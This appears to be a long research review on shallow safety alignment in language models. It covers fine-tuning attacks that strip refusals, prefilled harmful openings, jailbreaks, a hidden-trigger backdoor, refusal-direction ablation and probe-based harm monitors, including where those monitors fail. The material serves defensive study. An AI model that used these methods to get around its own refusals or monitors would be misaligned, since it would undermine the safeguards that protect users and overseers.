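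This doesn't explain shallow alignment, because it assumes that training can strengthen refusal at whichever position the developer chooses. The absorbing assumption also conflicts with the finding that a response can turn harmful after a long refusal. And the formula doesn't keep probabilities between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the probability of staying in refusal rises from 0.7 to about 1.5 after 65 steps unless one rescales it, as Kao and colleagues do in their numerical experiments.

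The tests on real models were small. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.42 after training with refusals only at the start of responses and 0.46 after training with refusals at varying depths. This difference was smaller than the spread between categories of request, and the model that judged the responses had only one billion parameters.

### Where the explanations disagree

If the training signal fades with position, the largest change should stay near the start of the output even when the decision to refuse comes later. If the change depends instead on uncertainty about the decision, or on the decision's effect on harm, it should be largest near the decision. In *ShallowDefend*, the change that mattered for safety came near the decision, which is evidence against a pure effect of position. The first tokens of an ordinary chatbot's response seem to matter because the decision to refuse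 comes there.

The success of Qi and colleagues' late-refusal examples is harder to interpret, since several theories predict it. The examples supply the missing data, but they also make the model's predictions wrong again. After a harmful beginning, the base model gives a refusal a very low probability, so the cross-entropy gradient is large. Young says that more data alone won't help and proposes a new objective that penalises the model at every position for failing to turn back. For supervised fine-tuning, the distinction between new data and a new objective is partly verbal, because changing the examples changes which outputs lower the loss.

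DPO separates the explanations better because its rejected responses can be complete harmful answers, so the training data may already include the middle of a harmful response. If the only problem were that training never reached such text, DPO should produce deeper refusal. Autoregressive consistency predicts that DPO won't help much, because the base model assigns high probability to the later harmful tokens and the gradient for lowering that probability is small. DPO also gives no example of what the model should write instead partway through a harmful response.

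Another test would be to start reinforcement learning from partly written harmful answers. Models rarely produce these in ordinary training, and if that is the main obstacle, late refusals should become common. Young's theory predicts this only if the scorer rewards the model for stopping. Progress might be slow at first under either explanation, because a model that refuses 2% of the time after a harmful beginning will produce few late refusals to reward, whereas in supervised training every example can include one.

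## Is it enough to protect the first tokens?

If a model's safety depends mainly on how its responses open, training that removes the safety should change the opening most, and preventing that change should keep the model safe. Researchers have tested both predictions by fine-tuning aligned models on harmful data. Such fine-tuning is also a practical problem, because some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Another kind of protection takes fewer resources because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and only sets the first token of each response.

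### Fine-tuning changes the opening first

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss, the gradient and the drift from the original aligned model (measured as KL divergence) were all largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each update used 64 examples, so six updates are fewer than four passes over the data.

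Harmless data can do some of the same damage. The attack success rate was 13.6% after ten updates on a dataset of database queries and 22.1% after ten on dialogue summaries. After more than 600 updates, the rates were only 14.9% and 25.5%, so most of the harm came in the first ten. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model confident in openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in these datasets go straight to the answer. Correcting the mismatch takes large updates at the first tokens, which may also disturb the refusal openings.

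### Holding the first five tokens in place

So far this is only a correlation, since the opening could change fastest without being what matters. To test it, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with an objective that limits how far each token's probability can move:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

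Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The gradient makes the effect easier to see. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the training token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The gradient at each token is then the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

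Before training, $r_t$ and the weight are both 1. If training then makes a token ten times more likely, the weight falls to 0.89 with $\beta_t=0.1$, to 0.48 with $\beta_t=0.5$, and to 0.02 with $\beta_t=2$, where learning at that position has almost stopped.

As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the objective becomes ordinary fine-tuning, up to a constant. As $\beta_t$ grows, the weight approaches a step function, and the loss approaches twice the amount by which the token's log-probability falls below the original model's. In that limit, a token contributes nothing to training once it is at least as likely as it was in the original model.

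Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five, and 0.1 after that, so the later tokens could change almost freely. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning on three kinds of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
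| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger (tested with the trigger) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The constrained models could still learn useful tasks. On dialogue summaries, Llama-2's score rose from 25.5 to 50.1, compared with 51.7 under ordinary fine-tuning. On database queries, it rose from 14.9 to 98.5, compared with 99.1. The gap was larger in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, compared with 41.7%. Gemma's constrained scores were within a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, and slightly higher on two.

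The best evidence about position comes from giving every token the same $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ throughout, the attack success rate on harmful answers was 86.2%. Strengthening the constraint on just the first five tokens cut it to 4.6%. With $\beta=2$ throughout, the rate was 0.5%, but math accuracy fell to 2.1%.

Part of the protection came from a learning-rate warm-up, however. Because the weight starts at 1, the earliest updates are unconstrained, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten. On harmful answers, the warm-up did nothing by itself (89.4%), but without it the constraint still left the rate of harmful responses at 29.1%. On the harmless dialogue summaries, the warm-up was what helped. Ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up gave 3.8%, while the constraint without one gave 23.1%. The harmless datasets are therefore weak evidence for protecting the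 first tokens in particular.

The constraint keeps the model opening with a refusal but leaves it nearly free to learn how harmful answers continue. There is no reason to expect such a model to stop if someone prefills a harmful opening, so the method protects shallow alignment without making it deeper.

Deeper training helped somewhat against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' other version of Llama-2, trained to recover from harmful openings, reached 55.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 88.9% for the standard model. But with the constraint and the warm-up it reached 5.2%, no better than the standard model's 4.6%. Against fine-tuning, constraining the first five tokens protected the model more than deeper training did.

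### The constraint does worse on newer models

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried the same constraint on four newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on 4,500 examples of an ordinary task mixed with 500 harmful ones. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the constrained models had attack success rates of 34.5% to 80.0%. That is better than the 77% to 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the original models' rates were all 16% or below.

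This isn't a clean replication, because Wang and colleagues used five times as many harmful examples, trained only small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and used a different judge. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The Qwen model that scored 80.0% on HarmBench after training on mathematics scored 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Still, the near-complete protection that Qi and colleagues found evidently doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

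Constraining every position can work worse than focusing on the first few. In an experiment using a news-classification task, Wang and colleagues penalised divergence from the aligned model across the whole response and the whole vocabulary. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 73.0%, compared with 45.5% for the constraint that focuses on the first five tokens. This makes sense if alignment is shallow, because the aligned model is itself unlikely to refuse partway through a harmful training answer, so staying close to it there preserves very little safety.

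Their own method therefore changes what the model has to match. It concentrates on 50 vocabulary items, such as "I" and "cannot", that the aligned model favours more than the base model does when refusing. It also mixes in the predictions the aligned model makes without seeing the user's request. These changes and a few refinements cut the rate to 13.5%, with the mixed-in predictions bringing the largest improvement. Keeping that correction at full strength for eight positions worked about as well as keeping it for 128, which again suggests that the opening matters most.

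*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) relies less on the aligned model's own predictions and uses a separate safety classifier to score partial responses. Training can then reinforce the safe segments of an answer and suppress the unsafe ones wherever they occur.

### Fixing the opening while the model writes

The first tokens can be protected during generation, without retraining the model. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 72 refusals from each model and counted how often each first token appeared. They then sampled the first token of every new response according to those frequencies and let the model write the rest as usual. The token was nearly always "I", which opened every refusal they collected from Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

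This small intervention made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, much less effective. Averaged over eight kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 78.5% to 8.0% for Vicuna-7B and from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates come from searching the responses for refusal phrases, but two people checked 50 apparently safe responses per model and found none that later turned harmful.

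"I" can begin "I cannot" or "I'd be happy to", so the model still has to choose between them at the next token. This is probably why the method does so little harm on ordinary requests. Fixing one token lowered Llama-2's usability score by about 1.5%. Fixing two lowered it by 11% with no gain in safety, and fixing four lowered it by 23.5% for a safety gain of about 3%. Fixing even one token had side effects in other models. Gemma-2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 12.0% to 20.8%, and the share of a set of coding problems that Qwen2.5 solved fell from 72.0% to 63.4%.

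As a control, Gu and colleagues forced responses to start with "Hi". Under one kind of jailbreak, this reduced Vicuna's attack success rate from 88% to 46%, while a refusal token reduced it to 6%. They conclude that the refusal token activates a safety mechanism that the model learned in training. But the control doesn't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that "I" is a more natural way to start a refusal than "Hi", and base models already tend to finish a refusal once it has begun.

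When a jailbreak disguised the request inside another task, Vicuna still complied 46% of the time and Qwen2.5 38%. SafeDecoding, an earlier method that adjusts the probabilities of the first two tokens, failed on 98% of these requests with Vicuna. If the model doesn't treat a request as harmful, a response that begins with "I" can just as easily continue into a helpful answer as a refusal.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern, although their first token begins the reasoning rather than the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single artificial token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and inserted it where an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 starts to reason. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2%. The token's effect depended on its position, since the rate was 41.9% when they trained a token in the same way but placed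 it before the user's prompt.

Under two kinds of jailbreak, however, the attack success rate fell only from 62.0% to 25.3% and from 50.8% to 23.2%. Yang and colleagues think that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. Fine-tuning the whole model on similar safety data lowered the two rates to 3.8% and 7.8%, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests (25.2% against 11.6%).

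### A refusal also has to continue

None of these methods trains the model on what should follow a refusal opening. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested whether that matters, using five models that can write code. They fine-tuned each on 300 harmful examples and then measured how often it complied with requests for malicious code. Their defence adds two terms to the training loss:

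$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The fine-tuning provider keeps eight harmful requests of its own. For these requests, the anchor term is the KL divergence between the current and original models' distributions at the first response token, and the refusal term is the cross-entropy loss on every token of a fixed, two-sentence refusal. Each training update includes both terms alongside the loss on the customer's examples.

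| Protection during fine-tuning | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchor the first-token distribution | 71.9% |
| Anchor it and train the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Train the whole refusal, without the anchor | 43.3% |
| Anchor it and train the whole refusal | 23.1% |

Training the whole refusal helped more than any protection confined to the first token, and adding the anchor nearly halved the rate again. The combination did better than either term alone for all five models on all three sets of test requests. It also made the models safer than the original models, whose rate averaged 52.0%. On a standard test of harmless programming, the defended models solved 48.4% of problems, compared with 38.2% after undefended fine-tuning.

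The individual figures are noisy, and each version used a single training seed. For Qwen2.5-Coder, anchoring alone gave 28.5%, and also training the first refusal token raised this to 79.2%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 76.7% to 47.2% and then to 92.4% as Tian and colleagues increased the weight on the anchor. Even so, the best anchor-only setting for each model was between 8 and 69 points worse than the combined defence, so a stronger anchor doesn't seem to substitute for the rest of the refusal.

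The rest of a refusal needs protecting too, because fine-tuning can leave the opening in place and still make the rest of the response harmful, even though base models can usually finish a refusal. One of Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave refusal openings a probability above 90% for 32 requests, and in 22 of those the rest of the response was harmful. The refusal term addresses this by training the model to continue a refusal. It doesn't teach the model to turn back from a harmful answer, because those eight examples don't contain any.

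The opening therefore strongly affects whether a response is safe, but protecting it is not enough. Changing the constraint on five opening tokens moved Llama-2's attack success rate by more than 80 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if safety were spread evenly along the response. But the opening controls the outcome only if the model goes on to write what the opening implies, and further training can stop it from doing so.

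## Does the model still recognise harm later in a response?

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer detect the harm, or may detect it and continue anyway. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, the first problem requires more or better safety data, and the second requires a better link between detection and behaviour. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two, so researchers look inside the network.

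### Reading harm from an inserted header

The usual tool is a *linear probe*. It takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$p(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Because the probe can only take a weighted sum, it works only if the hidden state already holds the information in a simple form. A more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself.

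Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful responses. They cut each response off at 500 tokens, temporarily inserted an assistant header after every 25 tokens, and recorded a hidden state from each header, which gave 600,000 training examples. The header probes were more than 99.5% accurate on new responses across several model families, while always answering "harmless" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

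In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, header states for harmful and harmless responses overlapped right after the prompt and moved apart as the response grew, while states from the last token written became harder to separate. This trend is less well supported than the overall accuracy because it comes from t-SNE plots, which flatten the hidden states into two dimensions and can distort distances.

The improvement at the header is expected, since longer text gives more evidence of harm. The poor result at the last token is surprising because the network has access to the same text there. A likely explanation is that a hidden state mainly carries what the model needs for its next prediction. In the middle of a sentence, the model needs to continue that sentence, while at an assistant header it needs to begin a response, which is where safety training taught it to choose between helping and refusing. The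 results for different inserted tokens support this explanation, since the token naming the assistant's role often worked best and every header token worked much better than a line break.

However, a single GPT model, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, wrote all the harmful responses in the training data, while the harmless ones came from two existing collections. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise that model's style. The same model wrote the harmful openings in the prefilling tests, so good results there don't rule this out.

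High accuracy is also easy to get on text similar to the training data. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to detect harmful requests in 15 models. When the test requests came from the same sources as the training data, methods that used hidden states had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. When harmful requests were reworded to look harmless and vice versa, the AUROC of a linear probe at the end of the instruction fell to 0.81, about the same as that of a classifier using an off-the-shelf text representation (0.79). The study tested requests, not responses, but its results are a good reason not to infer much from a probe's accuracy alone.

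### What the model writes after a new header

A probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model does, Zhang and colleagues let it write a little after the inserted header. They also turned this method into a defence.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the response so far, adds a header to the copy and has the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens include a refusal, the software sends it to the user and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. This lookahead requires no training.

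With 500 tokens of harmful text already in its response, Gemma-2-9B-IT almost never refused on its own. The lookahead raised its refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6% on four benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95% at the same depth on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and stayed at 90% or higher on all four benchmarks at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

The Claude test was less direct. Anthropic's interface didn't let Zhang and colleagues insert a header, so they added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant". They infer that this inserted a header, but they couldn't see the tokens the model received. The extra message restored refusals, but the header may not have been the cause.

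The prefilling results have another possible explanation. The user's harmful request is still in the context, and the model would refuse it if it were answering for the first time. A new header may prompt the model to answer the request again, whether or not it recognises harm in the text in between. These results therefore show that a long harmful answer doesn't disable refusal, but they don't show that the model recognises harm in the answer.

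Jailbreaks are a better test of that, because the model has already complied with the disguised request at the original header. If it refuses at a later header, the text generated since then is probably the reason. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, using 50 AdvBench requests and a check every 25 tokens. The last column is for a defence in which the probe stops the response.

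| Model | No defence | Lookahead | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The lookahead column is the best evidence that these models can act on harm in their own output. Repeated checks give a model several chances to refuse, which may account for part of the improvement. The header doesn't make models refuse indiscriminately, though, since the lookahead triggered refusals in at most 0.6% of Gemma's responses on seven standard benchmarks of harmless questions.

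In Ministral, the probe caught nearly every attack, but a new header produced a refusal in fewer than half. The objection to probes is largely right for Ministral, because the model often didn't act on the information present, even at the start of a new response. The Llama models acted on it much more reliably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model's existing safety training limits how well the lookahead works.

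The results in the probe column are also some evidence that the probe doesn't rely on writing style alone. The tested models wrote these harmful responses themselves, so a probe that recognised only the style of the GPT model in the training data should have missed most of them.

### Using the probe to stop a response

The probe defence needs only one pass through the network at each check. The software adds the header to a copy of the response, the probe classifies the resulting hidden state, and the software stops the response if the probe flags harm. In the prefilling tests, the defence caught nearly 100% of harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The system as a whole succeeded, but this is little evidence of how the model itself behaves, because the software stops the responses.

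False alarms were rare. With Gemma, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of responses on any of the seven standard benchmarks. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it flagged 0.4%, compared with 6.2% for the lookahead. These figures exclude the model's own refusals, and Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests even with no defence in place.

The software checks each response many times, so low error rates matter more than usual. If the probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless positions, and its errors were independent, 20 checks would stop about 10% of harmless responses. The measured rates are well below that.

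The probe also needs little time and memory, because it reuses the computations that the model has already stored for earlier tokens. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response is. A separate safety classifier has to process the text itself, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token response. The lookahead requires more computation than the probe. Writing 20 extra tokens for every 100 increases the text generated by up to 20%, and checking every 25 tokens, as in the jailbreak tests, increases it by up to 80%.

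The probe did slightly better than IBM's Granite Guardian, a strong separate classifier, in the prefilling tests and slightly worse against jailbreaks. After 500 harmful tokens in the Gemma test, the probe caught 99.7% to 100% of responses on the four benchmarks, while Granite Guardian caught 95.6% to 99.6%. Granite Guardian missed fewer jailbreaks on average for four of the five models in the table, but it flagged 8.6% of harmless XSTest requests in the Gemma test.

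Both defences let some harmful text through before a check catches it. The probe also needs access to hidden states, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn the checks off, so these defences mainly suit companies that host the model themselves.

Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as robust to fine-tuning, but their results are mixed. After 1,000 updates on ordinary instructions, Gemma's probe still caught over 99% of responses that began with 100 harmful tokens, but the success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from 2% to 44%. The signal is therefore less robust to ordinary fine-tuning than the prefilling results suggest.

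### Before the first response token

The lookahead makes the model repeat a choice that it normally makes once, before it has written anything. Earlier research had found signs of that choice in the hidden states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues, looked at the template tokens after the user's instruction and took the difference between two averages:

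$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for request $x$, and the sums run over sets of harmful and harmless requests. The result is the *refusal direction*. Removing it from the hidden states stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that Arditi and colleagues chose the direction by testing these effects rather than by how well it correlated with the labels. The direction is therefore much better evidence of what the model uses than a probe that only classifies well.

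Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 100%. They then tried a direction from the base model that pointed a quite different way. Removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 95%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to only 8%.

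Probes don't show whether safety training put the information there, but comparing the base and final models helps answer that. The refusal direction changed a great deal between the two, while a direction for whether a statement is true hardly changed. Training therefore seems to have built much of the mechanism for refusing. It didn't build all of it, since the base model's refusal direction made an intermediate version of Llama, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, refuse 85% of harmless requests.

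A refusal direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful requests used to find it are also the ones that the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by changing each in turn. Adding a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm. Even without intervention, a model can refuse an instruction that its hidden states represent as harmless. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal.

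Mishra and colleagues checked this separation by comparing models that refuse different requests. A score that reflects only the request should be equally high in a model that refuses and a model that complies, while a score that reflects the model's decision should be higher in the one that refuses. Their statistic is 0 for a score that all models share and about 0.45 for a direct estimate of whether the model is about to refuse. It was 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last template token before the response. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the decision to refuse appears at the template tokens.

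Although an inserted header is made of the same tokens, a header probe is unlikely to be detecting a coming refusal instead of harm, because the Ministral probe caught harmful responses that the model did not refuse at a new header. Mishra and colleagues also found that the type of probe matters. On reworded requests, a simple comparison of averages at the last template token scored 0.42 on their statistic, while probes trained on at least 500 labelled examples per class scored 0.12 to 0.18. A probe trained on 600,000 examples labelled for harm probably also learns more about harm than about whether the model will refuse.

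A model can fail to recognise harm in the request itself. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that when a harmful request was worded more softly but kept the same intent, the model's internal harm signal fell and the model was more likely to answer.

The harm signal may return once the response is under way. Chua and colleagues compared three jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. At the prompt, a persona attack suppressed the refusal signal, a rewording attack suppressed the harm signal, and an attack that hid the request in code suppressed both. During the response, both signals were strong for the persona and rewording attacks but only moderate for the code attack. Chua and colleagues think the signals come too late to change how the model responds, which the prompt has already determined. However, these measurements may overstate the signals' usual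 strength because they were taken at the response token where each attack's signal peaked.

If a model can continue a harmful response while a refusal signal is present, detecting harm is not enough to make it stop. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some of their layers to save computation, found the same gap between detection and refusal at the prompt. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as dangerous partway through the network but still led to a harmful answer.

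### How the training method changes refusal inside the network

Developers might hope to close this gap by changing how they train refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined how three training methods affect *refusal circuits*, the parts of the network that produce a refusal. They started from the base versions of three models. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the second added written reasoning before each answer. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that trains on the preferred answer while making the rejected one less likely.

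To find the circuits, they replaced one component's activity during a harmful request with its activity during a harmless one, and measured how much this shifted the balance between refusing and complying. They tested *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and *MLP blocks*, which process the information at each token. Components with a positive effect support refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

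| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | Even across components | MLP blocks dominate |
| With written reasoning | The last MLP block dominates (+0.90) | Uneven, with MLP blocks dominant | MLP blocks dominate, one against refusal (−0.36) |
| ORPO | Spread over MLP blocks | Even across components | MLP blocks dominate |

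The training method's effect on how concentrated refusal was varied between models. ORPO spread refusal more widely than supervised fine-tuning in Llama, while both methods spread it evenly in Gemma. Reasoning had a more consistent effect, giving MLP blocks the main role in all three models.

"Concentrated" here refers to parts of the network, not positions in the response. The experiments measured whether the model refused or complied at the start of its answer, so refusal could draw on many components and still be possible only at the start.

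A more even circuit didn't guarantee better behaviour either. ORPO and supervised fine-tuning both produced even circuits in Gemma, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, was 3.4% with ORPO and 44.2% with supervised fine-tuning. Both also made Gemma refuse about a third of harmless XSTest requests. The version trained with reasoning refused only 0.8% of them, but its attack success rate was 38.6%.

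Some of these differences may come from the data. The two supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. A model trained on fewer harmless prompts might refuse more often, whatever the training method.

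## Does refusal survive when a code model fills a gap?

In chat, the choice between helping and refusing usually happens at the assistant header, where the model's response begins. Code editors often use language models without this header. In *fill-in-the-middle* (FIM) generation, the model writes the missing code at the programmer's cursor, using the text on both sides. There is very little evidence about refusal in this setting, and none of it settles whether an aligned model that refuses a request for code in chat would also refuse to fill in the same code.

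### How a left-to-right model fills a gap

A left-to-right model predicts each token from only the tokens before it, so it normally can't use the text after a gap. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) got around this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by rearranging the training text. They cut a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, put a marker called a *sentinel token* before each part, and moved the middle to the end. The model then learned to predict the rearranged text one token at a time, as usual.

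Suppose the document is this short function:

```
def area(width, height):
    result = width * height
    return result
```

If the second line is the middle, the model reads the parts in the following order.

| Marker | Text after the marker |
| --- | --- |
| Start of prefix | `def area(width, height):` |
| Start of suffix | `return result` |
| Start of middle | `result = width * height` |
| End of text | (nothing) |

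To fill a gap in a new file, the software supplies everything up to the marker for the middle, and the model continues from there. With prefix $p$, suffix $s$ and middle $m$, the probability of the missing text is

$$\pi(m\mid p,s)=\prod_t \pi(m_t\mid p,s,m_{<t}).$$

The model still writes from left to right, and the gap still has a first token, at depth zero, but the end of the document is already in the context when the model writes that token. In training, the end-of-text token always came where the middle met the suffix, so a model that doesn't produce it within a reasonable length is often struggling to connect the two sides, according to Bavarian and colleagues.

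Bavarian and colleagues taught models to fill gaps by rearranging half of the training documents. They found that models of up to 6.9 billion parameters still predicted ordinary text as well as models trained without rearrangement. Adding the skill later by fine-tuning took a lot of extra computation, so developers have good reason to teach it during pretraining, before safety training begins.

### A refusal has no natural place in the gap

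Safety training teaches a model to refuse in reply to a user's message, but a model filling a gap in code has no such message to reply to. An apology in the middle of a function is a syntax error, and it doesn't connect the code before the gap to the suffix, which continues as if the missing code were there. Both problems make a refusal unlikely.

Filling a gap resembles prefilling, but the fixed text surrounds the model's output and the model hasn't written any of it. If an aligned model readily wrote harmful code from the first token of a gap, being at the start of the output would not be enough to trigger a refusal. Whether the model refused would depend on what comes just before that token. This would fit the finding that an inserted assistant header can restore refusal hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer.

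A model could still refuse inside a program. It could write a comment explaining why it won't continue, write a function that only raises an error, or end the text at once and leave the gap empty. Programs can hold plenty of prose. In Mistral's *Fim Endpoints*, the reference page for its gap-filling interface, a sample completion is a function header followed by a paragraph of English inside a documentation string. But a model trained on conversational refusals has probably seen few refusals in any of these forms. An evaluator that searches for stock phrases would also miss a refusal that leaves the gap empty.

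In practice, models seldom write prose in a gap. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned code models on ordinary programming tasks, using simple rules to flag outputs that contained natural language. The rules flagged about 0.2% of the gaps filled by three DeepSeek-Coder base models. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, they flagged 2.7% of all outputs and 25% of the incorrect ones. So chat training can carry over into this format to some extent, at least as a tendency to add explanations. The study doesn't show whether refusal also carries over, because none of the tasks gave the models a reason to refuse.

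### Base models filling gaps and chat models making edits

*From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct evidence. It aims to let chat models complete code without the special gap-filling format. In its method, *search-and-replace infilling*, a comment marks where code is missing. The model copies the marked place and the surrounding lines, then rewrites that passage with the gap filled. Because this is an ordinary chat request, the response starts after an assistant header.

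They tested the method on SAL, a benchmark of attacks on code-completion tools, with one set of direct attacks and another of more complex ones. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Format | Direct attacks | Complex attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | Gap filling | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction-tuned | Search and replace | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, base | Gap filling | 98.2% | 95.4% |
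| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | Search and replace | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Commercial completion tool | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The Copilot figures come from the 2025 study that introduced the benchmark, so they may not describe the current product.

A drop in usable edits can't account for the fall of about 90 points in attack success between DeepSeek-V3's base version and its chat model. On SAFIM, a benchmark of ordinary gap-filling problems, the chat model solved 73.7% with search and replace, about six points less than the 79.6% the base version solved by gap filling. Some models do have trouble with the search-and-replace format. Gemini 2.0 Flash often left out the marker and scored 19.8% on SAFIM with search and replace, compared with 62.8% when Zhang, Cui and colleagues described the task in words.

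Safety training is a much more likely reason. The base models had none, and the base models that Qi and colleagues tested complied with most harmful requests even without a gap. A rate near 100% for a base model filling gaps is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that the gap increased compliance.

The format changed along with the model, however. The chat models had an assistant header and written instructions. They also began by copying existing code, so the first tokens of a compliant response were harmless. And they could change the lines next to the gap, which a gap-filling model has to leave alone, so they had less need to write something that fit those lines. The chat models used this freedom in another test, where the researchers scrambled some of the code near the gap. DeepSeek's chat model produced exactly the right code 24.5% of the time, and the base model never did.

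Separating the effects of training and format would also require results for the base models using search and replace and for the instruction-tuned models filling gaps, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues don't report. Their results are good evidence that using a base model for code completion leaves out a lot of protection, but weak evidence about position, because an attack success rate for the whole output doesn't show where a refusal began or whether an aligned model would have refused when filling a gap.

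The researchers also measured the low rates in existing chat models, not in the specialised SRI-Coder models they went on to train. They trained those from base models on about 80,000 examples, only 100 of which concerned safety.

### The same models, asked in words and in code

*RMCBench* (2024) comes closer to holding the model constant. It tested 11 language models on requests for malicious code. On average, they refused 40.4% of requests that described the code in words, but only 11.5% of those that included malicious code to complete or translate. Llama-2-13B, which refused most often when asked in words, refused 19.4% of the time when given code. The paper suggests that refusals drop because code in the input draws a model's attention away from safety.

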